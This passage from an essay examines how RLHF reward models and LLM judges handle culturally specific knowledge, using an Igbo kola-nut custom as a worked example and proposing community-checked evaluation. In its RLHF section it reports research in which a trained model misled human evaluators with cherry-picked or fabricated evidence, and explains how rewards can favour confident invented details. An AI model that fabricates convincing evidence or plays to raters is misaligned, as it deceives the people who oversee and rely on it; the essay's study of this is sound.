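The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. If both answers are false, the rewards can show which one raters prefer, but the votes give no evidence that both are bad. The formula also doesn't account for why the votes split. A 58.5% share could mean that everyone knows the facts and tastes differ slightly, or that a tenth of the raters know something the rest don't.

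In the last step, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Let β be the strength of that penalty. In the textbook version, complete training multiplies the odds of *A* over *B* by

*e*<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>

Suppose the model wrote the vivid and the plain answer equally often before training. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.34 multiplies the odds of the vivid answer by about 31, so the trained model writes it 97% of the time. Real training rarely goes this far, but it shifts the model in the same direction. A slight preference among raters can become something the model does nearly every time.

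The table shows what happens to the invention as more raters spot it. The last column assumes complete training with β at 0.1.

| Raters who spot the invention | Single votes it wins | Three-rater majorities it wins | Its reward advantage | Its share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 72% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 63% | 0.34 | 97% |
| 23% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
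| 40% | 39% | 34% | −0.45 | 1% |

The invention no longer wins a majority once 23% of raters spot it. In general, if a share *v* of the unaware raters prefers the vivid answer, the break-even point is 1 − 1/(2*v*). That is 9% if *v* is 55%, and 37.5% if *v* is 80%. In an ordinary pool of local crowdworkers, easily enough raters will spot an invention about national festival food, but far too few will spot one about a single town's wedding rite.

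The reward model will rarely encounter the same wedding twice, so it has to generalize. It can learn from pairs like this to reward vivid details about ritual, whether they are true or invented. This does little harm when the language model has learned accurate details, but when it hasn't, it gets a higher reward for inventing details than for leaving them out.

Developers could miss this even if they test their reward models. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven existing tests and found that none assesses cultural awareness. One of the seven is a general test translated into other languages. A reward model's score on that test barely predicted how well a language model handled cultural questions after training with that reward model, whereas its score on the researchers' own test, CARB, predicted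 this fairly well.

Zhang and colleagues also altered answers to see how the rewards changed. In one version they changed the cultural content, such as the custom itself, but kept the name of the culture. In others they removed the name, reworded the sentences or switched the language. The weaker reward models reacted more to these surface changes than to the change in content. The best ones reacted more to the content, although the paper's abstract obscures this somewhat by describing the fault as general. A good reward model is therefore less likely to miss a Japanese custom labelled as Igbo. The experiment didn't include the harder test of an invented custom that sounds Igbo.

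Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, usually with direct preference optimization. This method is based on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the 58.5% would push the model in the same direction.

### Do raters really prefer a confident mistake?

The worked case assumes that raters who can't spot an invention tend to like it. The best direct evidence for something similar is a few years old. Hosking and colleagues told several 2023 models to answer either assertively or cautiously, without showing crowdworkers the instruction. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive answers.

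Crowdworkers thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that the tone caused the high scores, because good answers may also sound more confident. The researchers who supplied the "expert" verdicts were also testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

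The finding is still worrying for heritage, because an accurate account of a custom that varies needs hedges such as "in some areas," which make the account sound less sure.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes more convincing. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, answered questions about long stories by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Thirty-five people hired through the platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the story. After RLHF with one reward model, these evaluators accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0%, although the model's accuracy barely improved. The trained model supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence.

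In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code behind this result and found that the reward model was never given the story. The language model was given so little of it during training that at least 86% of the questions were impossible to answer. Neither model could learn to favour correct answers, so it's unsurprising that the language model learned to sound persuasive. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human ratings, but the original numbers are now poor evidence about RLHF in general.

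The results obtained without the full stories may be better evidence about RLHF for oral tradition. Chandna and colleagues reasonably call the missing stories a bug, but this is the normal situation when a reward model scores an account of one town's wedding. Nobody has written the full story down, so nobody can give it to the reward model, and the language model may never have read it either. When the critics withheld the stories again in a further run with the newer model, RLHF no longer made the model less accurate, but the model barely learned to do better than guessing.

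More recent studies look mostly at how much a preference label means. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts, then secretly swapped their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. The texts were unfamiliar to them, as most accounts of ritual would be to most raters. Someone who doesn't notice that her choice has changed probably had no strong reason for the original one.

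Wu also corrupted a reward model's training labels and used the model's scores to pick the best of several answers. With half the labels corrupted, the picks were no better than random. But the scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the picks were improving.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data about harmful answers. This reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, so the results depend heavily on who is in the pool. Removing inconsistent raters wouldn't help with invented rites, though, because a rater can consistently prefer the vivid answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions may push many raters in the same direction, and proposes an audit to check. If they do, hiring more people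 on the same terms won't average the bias away.

Reward models can then exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated surface features of answers, such as length, and compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges with those of people. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. In the wedding example, the vivid answer's reward advantage could therefore be larger than the raters' votes justify. The paper's remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the showy feature is marked as the worse one. That might reduce the reward for vivid detail, but it would penalize true details along with false ones.

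### What is public about the raters

Much of the public detail about raters comes from journalists and the workers. Google told The Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters and that their ratings are one of many aggregated data points, which help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models." If so, Google doesn't train a reward model on these ratings. They could still favour invention indirectly, because a company that compares two versions of a model by their average ratings and releases the higher-rated one is selecting for what raters like.

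According to the workers, the Google contractor GlobalLogic built up a group of nearly 2,000 "super raters," most of them in the United States and working in English. They included former teachers, writers and people with doctorates in physics. By September 2025 the contractor's whole rating workforce was down to about 1,500. Google also uses other suppliers, and the total isn't public, though The Nation (2025) reports an estimate of up to 12,000.

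Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* (2026), an Italian summary of reporting by 404 Media, describes how OpenAI's contractors do more than choose between two answers. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and compares four answers, noting at least three ways in which they do or don't meet OpenAI's expectations. She then scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and explains her choice in writing. Medical, legal and financial answers without sources get extra attention, but an unsourced answer about a funeral rite apparently doesn't. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people review Claude's conversations in a similar way.

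Several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the training, according to *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026), another summary of 404 Media's reporting. A contractor who asked a chatbot whether the Igbo bury the fifth lobe might well get a confident yes, since some models accepted most of the fake proverbs in the Persian test.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, has the largest set of workers' answers on these points, but it surveyed only 160 data workers in the United States in 2025. It found that 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey circulated on social media and through worker networks, so unhappy workers were probably more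 likely to answer. Even if the true share of workers who regularly get tasks without adequate training were half as high, raters would often be judging things they know little about.

### Have experts, rubrics and search replaced the simple pipeline?

A developer could reply that this describes the RLHF of 2022. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "confidence bias," the preference for a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data, and suggests expert labels, fact-checking and retrieval (giving the model documents to work from) as remedies. Developers use versions of these. OpenAI's contractors write their reasons, and Google's have had to rate whether an answer is true and cites accurate sources. The single overall vote in the worked case therefore simplifies what large companies do now.

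Some raters are experts. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, pays an average of $105 an hour and up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry. AI companies are looking for doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors, among others. The article's examples include no folklorists or anthropologists, but they are only a selection. Mercor also hires wine hobbyists, so it evidently doesn't require professional qualifications and could in principle hire an Igbo elder.

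Expertise in the wrong field does little to help a rater judge an answer about a wedding. One super rater told The Guardian that he had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, which he knew nothing about. Experts can also run out of time. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), a communications specialist describes a client that sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. When all votes count equally, two unqualified raters will still outvote a qualified colleague 42% of the time.

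Rubrics help by scoring accuracy separately from style, but a rater who can't check a claim still has to enter an accuracy score. Suppose raters give the wedding answers 0 to 2 points for accuracy. The 10% who spot the invented claim give the vivid answer 0, and the rest see nothing wrong and give it 2. The vivid answer then averages 1.8 and the plain answer 2, so the vivid answer ties overall if it averages 0.2 more for style.

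If raters could answer "I can't judge" and the unaware ones did, every remaining mark for accuracy would be a 0. With three randomly chosen raters, all three would choose that option in 73% of cases (0.9 cubed). The developer would then have a blank instead of a false pass, and would know that the answer still needed someone qualified to judge it. This depends on raters recognizing what they don't know. Raters who lose pay for a blank, or who take a well-written paragraph as sufficient proof, will still give the answer a 2.

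Zhang and colleagues applied criteria to the reward model itself, by training small language models to write out criteria for a good answer in a given culture before choosing an answer. One of these models went from 62.6% to 78.8% on CARB, where guessing would give 25%. Another criteria-writing method scored 75.5% after training on the same data, so most of the gain probably came from the training.

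CARB is also an easier test for this method than heritage would be. Its wrong answers come from models given reference material from a mismatched culture, so a reward model can do well by detecting that an answer about Thailand describes somewhere else. The wedding answer is about the right people but describes them incorrectly, so even a reward model with excellent criteria would need information about what happens at the wedding.

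Fact-checking with search is the most promising of the three against invention. In the repaired experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training improved accuracy by 23 percentage points once the reward model could see the source. A developer can supply the source in the same way for a question about the dates of Florence Cathedral or a verse of the Qur'an.

An answer can agree with its source and still be wrong. Engadget reported that Google responded to criticism of its raters by pointing to a new benchmark, which checks whether an answer accurately reflects the documents the model was given. An answer that followed either Unya or Isidienu on the six-lobed kola nut would pass, even if it didn't tell the reader that the two disagree.

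When a search finds no record of a custom, the developer has to decide whether to penalise the model for including it. Without a penalty, the model is still rewarded for inventing a rite. A penalty teaches it to leave out most inventions, but also real customs that survive only in speech. Penalising unsupported details is still the better policy, but it would leave the best-documented traditions with the fullest answers. A small community could correct that only by publishing its customs, including some it might have preferred to keep to itself.

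## Can a language model do the judging instead?

Many developers use language models to judge other models' answers, mainly because human judges are expensive. Ayad and colleagues paid $3,022.50 for the 1,860 human labels in their study of AI behaviour in 12 countries, or about $1.63 per label. A model then scored roughly 9,100 conversations. Five human labels for each of those conversations would have cost about $74,000. All the model use in the project, including writing the conversations, cost $1,300.

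LLM judges are also fast. Lee and colleagues had six models produce 187,800 ratings of their 626 images. At half a minute per rating, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to produce that many.

A third attraction is repeatability, since a model applies the same instructions to every answer and doesn't get tired. But repeatable verdicts can still be wrong, and in practice how repeatable they are depends on the model. *JuICE* tested several open models with four wordings of the same instructions, asking whether particular sentences contained an error. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 barely changed across the four wordings, while that of one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models averaged 53%, with a spread of about 20 points.

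The main worry is that a judge has the same gaps as the model it judges. Suppose a model describes 70 of 100 customs correctly and fabricates its descriptions of the other 30. A judge built on the same model has the same 30 gaps, so it can't recognize any of the fabrications. An unrelated judge with 30 gaps in random places would have accurate information about roughly 21 of those 30 customs. Both judges would get the same score on a quiz about all 100 customs, so the quiz wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Real models probably fall between these two cases because they are trained on many of the same web pages.

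Special training doesn't remove this problem. *ExCAM* built about 39,000 examples from nine existing tests and used about 26,000 of them to train a judge to find cultural errors. On examples it hadn't seen, the judge told faulty ones from sound ones about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better than GPT-5. But many of the errors were obvious, such as claims that no Germans like schnitzel or that Christmas is the most important family holiday in China. A language model had written about 40% of the errors, and most of the rest were wrong answers to quiz questions. The paper acknowledges that the judge may favour models trained on similar data and can't assess cultural knowledge it lacks. It would therefore probably miss an invented wedding rite attributed to a single town.

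### Jasmine and other errors that judges miss

*JuICE* is the most detailed study so far of what LLM judges overlook. Three models wrote 1,050 short stories, creative ideas and pieces of how-to advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. They wrote in English for the United States, and in both English and the country's main language for the other three. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small mistakes wouldn't dominate the results.

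The 44 human readers were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country. Two of them read each text separately, marked anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong and explained why. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Each reader then checked the errors the other had marked, and both checked the errors the models had marked. The researchers kept an error only if everyone who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

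The researchers sorted these errors into categories adapted from Qadri and colleagues' work on thick evaluation. They counted simple language mistakes and verifiably false statements as thin errors, and errors of tone, fit, scope, connotation and missing context as thick ones. Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found.

In one story set in Indonesia, the scent of jasmine is "typically a harbinger of peace." Indonesians use jasmine in funeral rites, and many, especially in Java, take a sudden smell of it as a sign that a spirit is near, so an Indonesian reader would wonder why the character isn't frightened. A fact-checker would find little to object to, because jasmine does grow in Indonesia and smells pleasant.

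The researchers then tested newer models as judges on the finished set of errors. Recall (*R*) is the share of the known errors that a judge finds. Precision (*P*) is the share of its own flags that match a known error. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a recall of 0.55, a precision of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.51. GPT-5.5 was close behind, with an F1 of 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged less and a higher share of its flags were correct, with a precision of 0.55, but its recall was only 0.36.

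The table shows how much of each type of error the six best judges found.

| Type of error | An example from the study | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | The Indonesian word for soybeans used for soy milk | 36–72% |
| False fact | A degree that an Indonesian university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotation | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
| Wrong scope | Religious activities at an Indonesian school treated as if they were all Islamic study | 28–47% |
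| Missing context | A list of Indonesia's religions without Catholicism or Confucianism | 19–31% |

Missing context is hard to mark, because two readers who notice the same omission may highlight different words. That can't fully explain the judges' poor results, because they also did badly on missing context when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error.

That simpler task also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a judge. Claude Opus 4.7 was right about 85% of the sentences but found only 24% of the faulty ones. The published figures imply that about 18% of the sentences had an error, so a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82% of the time.

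### What the 0.51 is worth

The F1 of 0.51 is probably too high in one respect and too low in another. It is too high because models identified many of the known errors. People marked an average of 2.3 errors per text, GPT-5.1 marked 3.3 and Gemini 3 Pro marked 4.9. The two best judges are newer versions of those two models and may tend to notice the same things. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge found more than 48% of them.

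The score is also harsh, because the set doesn't contain every error. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 flagged something, the human checkers agreed 84% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the country. Yet the newer Gemini has a measured precision of only 46%. Many of its flags probably point to real errors that nobody had marked before, which the benchmark counts as false alarms, since the model is unlikely to have become that much worse.

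People agreed with each other's flags less often, between 64% and 87% of the time. The models may have flagged faults that were easier to confirm. They may also have written more persuasive explanations, which would make the high agreement less trustworthy.

The comparison of thick errors also needs care, because Gemini 3 Pro marked about twice as many errors as people did. It probably found at least as many thick errors overall, even though they made up a smaller share of its total. A Gemini model also sorted most of the errors into types. On a sample, its agreement with human labels was moderate (a kappa of 0.56), about the same as the agreement between people (0.59). The low recall on human-found errors is better evidence against replacing people, because the judges missed more than half of what local readers noticed.

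An error counted only if every checker agreed, so 7,470 is a cautious count, but this rule also excludes lone objections, which can matter a good deal for heritage. The readers were mostly young, with nobody over 44 outside the American group and 80% of the Koreans under 25. The texts covered everyday topics such as food, holidays, sport, family, school and work in four countries with a great deal of writing online. LLM judges would probably do worse on the funeral rites of one town, though nobody seems to have tested this.

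### Better instructions, local models and web searches

The researchers tried to improve the judges by giving them definitions of the error types and examples of each. With both, Gemma 4 found 38.5% of the errors instead of 34.0%, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. Its F1 rose from 0.431 to 0.441, which is less than it usually varies when the instructions are reworded.

The gain was 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. With definitions and examples, two Gemini models found 10 to 12 percentage points more of the thick errors, though their F1 fell slightly. Giving Gemma examples of only thin errors made it worse at finding four of the five thick types. Definitions and examples are therefore worth using if a qualified person will check what the judge flags and discard the extra false alarms, but they offer almost no benefit to a developer who relies on the judge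 alone.

Models built for a particular region didn't help. A model that writes good Korean isn't necessarily good at criticizing Korean texts. EXAONE 4.5, a Korean model, scored 0.24 on them, while Gemma 4, about the same size, scored 0.40.

Checking claims against sources did even worse. Another pipeline extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the texts and counted any unsupported claim as an error. Its F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it apparently included language mistakes, which a fact-check isn't designed to find. But the pipeline also missed errors in meaning. One text mentioned *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, and a search confirmed that definition. Korean readers still marked the passage as wrong because it treated *han* as mourning for the dead, while the feeling is much broader and tied to the country's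 history.

Search remains useful for dates, quotations and architects, but it can't tell a developer whether a true statement is in the right place.

### Judges that mark too kindly

Judges that give scores instead of flagging errors tend to be generous. *DIWALI* had seven small models rewrite American school maths problems for Indian readers. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs on a Tuesday. One model renamed him Rohan and moved the sale to the festival of Diwali, but had him selling CDs, which have no particular connection with the festival.

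Five research students from different parts of India rated 50 rewritten problems per model for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. Two small LLM judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored the models' rewritten problems on the same scale. The LLM judges' average scores were 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than the students', but the LLMs may have scored more than 50 problems per model.

Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct this, because the Mistral judge overrated the best model by about half a point and the worst by about two and a half. People's averages for the seven models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68, while the Mistral judge gave all seven between 3.17 and 3.35. Both judges also gave their highest score to the Mistral model, which people ranked fourth. The Mistral judge may have favoured its own output, but the Llama judge also ranked the Mistral model first, and it ranked its own output fourth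 even though people ranked that output first.

These judges were small models, and much stronger ones exist, but those can still give too few low marks. Lee and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate the same images of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture that the human groups had rated, on a scale from 1 to 5. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2. On 213 images that American raters scored at 2 or below, each model did so at most 24% of the time.

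American raters scored the American images an average of 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese images 0.85 points higher. The models hardly distinguished between the two sets, scoring the American images only 0.16 points higher.

This makes the model judges' ratings appear to reflect one culture's taste. On Chinese images, their ratings differed from the American raters' by an average of 1.83 points and from the Chinese raters' by 0.94. The smaller gap doesn't show that the models understand Chinese taste, because the Chinese raters liked these images more than the American raters did, and a judge that gave every image a 4 would also have come closer to the Chinese ratings.

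Lee and colleagues found that some tilt remained after they told the models to answer as an American would. The scores moved closer to American ratings, but five of the six models stayed nearer to the Chinese view of the Chinese images. Showing the models five images with human ratings didn't make them give low marks more often, and it moved their scores slightly further from the American ratings. Whether an American or a Chinese company had built the model made a difference of only about 0.1 points. The set favours images that the two groups rated differently, so the size of the tilt may not be the same for accounts of ritual.

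The African study of stories about diabetes suggests that the same model judges can suit one community and fail another. Their scores correlated closely with the Luo readers' scores (0.82 to 0.89) but were 35 to 45 points too high for the Xichangana readers' stories. A developer should check both the correlation and the size of the difference, because correlation ignores a constant difference. A judge that scored every story 40 points higher than the readers did would still have a perfect correlation of 1.

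### Agreement with whom?

Ayad and colleagues compared four LLM judges with five crowdworkers in each of their 12 countries. The raters read short scenarios and answered "yes," "partially" or "no" to whether an AI showed a certain behaviour, such as political bias. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a weighted kappa of 0.633 with the human majorities. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose because it was cheaper, reached 0.631 and matched the majority label 67.7% of the time.

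These figures compare well with the agreement between the raters themselves, where kappa was only 0.28 overall, ranging from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France. A majority label hides this disagreement, so a judge can agree fairly well with the French majority even though French raters hardly agree with each other. The judges did best in the countries where raters agreed most. Ayad and colleagues also found that the judges' verdicts varied less between countries than people's did, as if the models were predicting the same typical rater everywhere.

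The design may have made agreement easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four judges, wrote the scenarios and a ready-made reason for each answer, so people and judges were choosing among one model's interpretations.

A language model can agree with every human rater and still miss an objection to the question they were asked. One scenario for the Philippines concerns *usog*, a folk belief that a stranger's greeting or gaze can make a child ill. The AI in the scenario rejects the belief and names medical causes but helps to keep a log of the symptoms. Raters had to decide whether this was "delusional sycophancy," which means reinforcing a user's fantastical beliefs. All three ready-made answers assumed that the AI should correct the belief. That may be good medical practice, but a folklorist or a Filipino grandmother might object to treating *usog* as a delusion.

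### Testing a judge for one community

An LLM judge can help identify possible faults, but its approval is much less informative. People accepted most of the faults that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 flagged, but no LLM judge found more than about half of those people had noticed.

A model judge is safest for checking linguistic quality, at least in languages that tests have shown it handles well. In the Igbo study, the judge's kappa with the linguist was 0.833 for linguistic quality but only 0.112 for accuracy. A judge can also reasonably check whether an answer matches a document the developer supplies, such as a museum's record of when it bought a statue. Its judgment shouldn't be final on connotation, missing context or unwritten customs. It also can't decide whether a community permits an answer. Even asking it may do harm, because sending an account of a secret rite to a company's model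 shares the rite with another outsider.

A developer can find out how much a judge knows about one community by testing it on details the community has checked. Suppose elders from a town near Nsukka provide 60 true details about its weddings and funerals, all appropriate to share, and make up 60 plausible false ones. The true details should include some unusual ones, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything unfamiliar will score higher than its knowledge warrants. The judge then sees all 120 in random order.

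Let *c* be the share of false details that the judge flags, *a* the share of true details that it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of false details in the model's ordinary answers. If the judge passes a detail, the chance that it is false anyway is

*b*(1 − *c*) / (*b*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 60 false details and 6 of the 60 true ones, so *c* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.1. If half the details in ordinary answers are false, a detail that passes has a 40% chance of being false, which is little better than the 50% before the check. A flagged detail has an 80% chance of being false, so the developer should take the flags seriously and ignore the passes. If nine in ten details were false, 86% of those that passed would be false.

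A judge that gets a perfect score on a short test may still miss some false details in later use. One that misses 10% of false details would still catch all 30 in a 30-detail test about 4% of the time. A perfect score on 60 false details rules out a miss rate above about 5%, with roughly 95% confidence.

At least two elders who didn't write the questions should take the same test separately. If they disagree about a detail, the judge's answer on it can't be marked right or wrong, and the disagreement may reveal a variant. Where elders agree with each other as little as the French raters did, the test would first need better questions.

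The developer should keep the results separate for each community and each kind of check. The 14 judges in *JuICE* had an average F1 of 0.42 on texts in Bengali and 0.21 on American texts in English. The Bengali score was higher because those texts had more plain language mistakes, which are easier to find, not because the models know Bangladesh better than the United States. Half of the errors in the American texts were thick. A single average would have hidden this, and so would a test that only covered language.

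Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of people separately. For heritage, the groups may need to be as small as two villages. The developer would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the judge, and keep the test items private so they didn't end up in a later model's training data.

Some communities won't have the time to write 120 test items for a technology company, or won't want to. The developer then can't tell how often the judge is wrong about their customs, and shouldn't use the error rate from a neighbouring people whose elders did take part.

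## How can a small number of qualified judges be put to best use?

An elder who gives a developer ten hours won't get through many answers. For *ExpertQA* (2023), people with formal training and at least three years' work in a field judged model answers to questions in that field, and took nearly 14 minutes per answer. At that pace, ten hours is enough for 43 answers. Some of that time would go on details that somebody else could have checked, such as the botanical name of the kola nut.

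### Sending out claims instead of answers

A developer can save much of this time by asking each judge only about the claims that need that judge:

1. Ask the community which topics are open to checking before showing anyone an answer, since some knowledge may be restricted.
2. Split each answer into separate claims, and write down the place and group that each one covers.
3. Merge repeats. If forty answers say that five lobes mean children, the elders need to judge this only once.
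4. Send each claim to someone with the competence to judge it. If the question is whether anyone should say it at all, send it to the people with standing.
5. Record the verdict with the judge's town, the date, the reason and any dissent.
6. Correct the answer and have a community member read it as a whole.

The last step is necessary because splitting an answer into parts hides some of its faults, such as mixing the customs of two villages in one wedding.

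Judges need more verdicts than "true" and "false." "Contested" means that informed people disagree. That disagreement is itself a finding about the tradition, so the developer should report it rather than keep asking people until someone settles it. "Not ours to confirm" covers another town's custom, another family's story and restricted knowledge. Using one label for all three reveals less to the developer, who can't tell why the judge refused. Judges also need a way to say that they can't tell. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, lawyers could click "Skip Task" when a task fell outside their practice area.

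Recording dissent can also improve later predictions. *Jury Learning* (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate online comments. When averaged over groups of ten annotators, its predictions typically differed from the group's real average by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a model trained in the usual way on combined ratings. A heritage panel would produce far less data, but a developer can try this method only if it stores each judge's verdict as well as the majority's.

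### The kola-nut answer, claim by claim

Suppose the model's answer about the five-lobed nut now makes seven claims. A crowdworker, a scholar of Igbo religion and three elders from two towns near Nsukka are available to check them. The elders' replies in this example are made up.

| Claim | Who judges it | Verdict | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Igbo use *Cola acuminata* in ritual | Crowdworker | True | Keeps it |
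| People call a five-lobed nut *oji omumu* | Elders | True in both towns | Keeps it and names the area |
| It means children and prosperity | Elders and scholar | True; the scholar adds Opata's reading, the power of being many | Keeps it and records the other reading |
| Six lobes are a great blessing | Elders and scholar | Contested | Gives both readings |
| The host must bury the fifth lobe beside the door | Elders | No known holder; one elder is unsure | Removes it and saves it for the next panel |
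| The custom is 3,000 years old | Scholar | No evidence for the figure | Removes it |
| The eldest man's prayer names certain ancestors | Elders | Not ours to confirm | Removes it |

The elder who is unsure remembers her grandmother burying something by the door after a birth. A majority vote would have discarded her comment. A developer who records it can use it to ask the next panel whether anyone buries part of a kola nut when a child is born.

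The corrected answer might read: "The Igbo use the nuts of *Cola acuminata* in ritual. In some towns near Nsukka, people call a nut with five lobes *oji omumu* and take it as a sign of children and prosperity. Some Igbo writers call six lobes a blessing, while others call them bad luck."

The developer should apply the verdicts directly rather than ask ordinary raters to choose between the two versions, because those raters might still prefer the one with the buried lobe. An elder who reads the whole text may still object that it sounds like fortune-telling, when the main purpose of the nut is to welcome a guest. Judging the seven claims separately would not have revealed that problem.

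### Turning judgements into a rubric

Elders can save more time by writing down what a good output must contain, so that other people or a model can apply the list. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, tried this with pictures of six objects:

- Ten blind or low-vision people in the UK discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.
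- Nine people from Tamil Nadu discussed the *mridangam*, a drum, and *pallanguzhi*, a board game played with shells or seeds.
- Eight people from Kerala discussed the *Kasavu* saree and the *Chundan Vallam*, a long racing boat.

In online workshops, participants said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, and why. Then they listed the features that mattered most. The blind and low-vision participants usually came with a sighted friend or relative, and the facilitator read out a description of each picture. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five.

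Johnson and colleagues turned the comments into 48 yes/no criteria, and a picture had to meet every criterion for its object. Participants in all the workshops wanted objects that would work and that nobody could mistake for something else. A cane with a curved handle, for example, looks like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. One participant said of the saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree."

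For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write its own rubrics. Some were reasonable, but the one for the braille notetaker required a screen "for visual feedback," which is useless to a blind person. The one for the *mridangam* left out the black circle on the drumheads that gives the instrument its tone.

The community rubrics matched the participants' majority verdicts on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers acknowledge that this is a weak test because the rubrics came from the same discussions. The rubrics were also stricter than the participants. Calculated from the published percentages, majorities accepted about 19 of the 64 pictures of Indian objects, while about 10 passed under the rubrics. Part of this gap comes from the researchers' decision to count "needs improvement" as acceptance. All 16 *mridangam* pictures failed under their rubric, including two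 that the majority accepted, yet agreement was still 88%.

### How well a model applied the rubrics

The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object. The team member who had run the workshops on an object applied its rubric by hand, and GPT-4o applied the same rubric five times. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

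| Object | Passed by the person | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement from rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| *Pallanguzhi* | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| *Mridangam* | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| *Kasavu* saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| *Chundan Vallam* | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only object on which GPT-4o did better than rejecting every picture would have. Across all six objects, the person agreed with about 45% of its passes and 94% of its rejections, although 85% of all the pictures were bad. If a developer showed users every picture GPT-4o passed, most of those pictures would break the rubric.

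GPT-4o's accuracy varied greatly by criterion. It agreed with the person 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% on whether the braille was valid. It reported valid braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, compared with 10% for the person. GPT-4o is an old model and the researchers didn't try to tune it, so a newer one would probably do better. A developer can still check a model's reliability on each criterion separately and have people judge the criteria where it is unreliable.

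### What the rubrics left out

Some of what the participants said never reached the rubrics. They disagreed about whether a cane with red tape was a proper guide cane, so the researchers left the tape out, although they had also learned in the workshops that a red band often means the user is both deaf and blind. A picture of such a cane can pass as an ordinary guide cane, and nobody reading the rubric will learn the difference. Marking the tape as "contested" and giving the reason would have kept that information.

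The blind participants also consistently preferred notetakers with a braille keyboard, partly because they want more public investment in accessible technology. The rubric accepts an ordinary keyboard too, which is factually correct because both kinds of notetaker exist, but a community has standing to say how it prefers to be represented.

The facilitators knew other things that the rubrics didn't record. When a colleague who hadn't engaged with the participants applied the guide-cane rubric, the colleague's final labels matched the facilitator's on only 64% of the pictures. The saree rubric forbids "heavy embellishments," which the colleague took to rule out any decoration, but the facilitator knew that participants had accepted a decorated gold border. Example pictures beside each criterion would help, as would the participants' own explanations.

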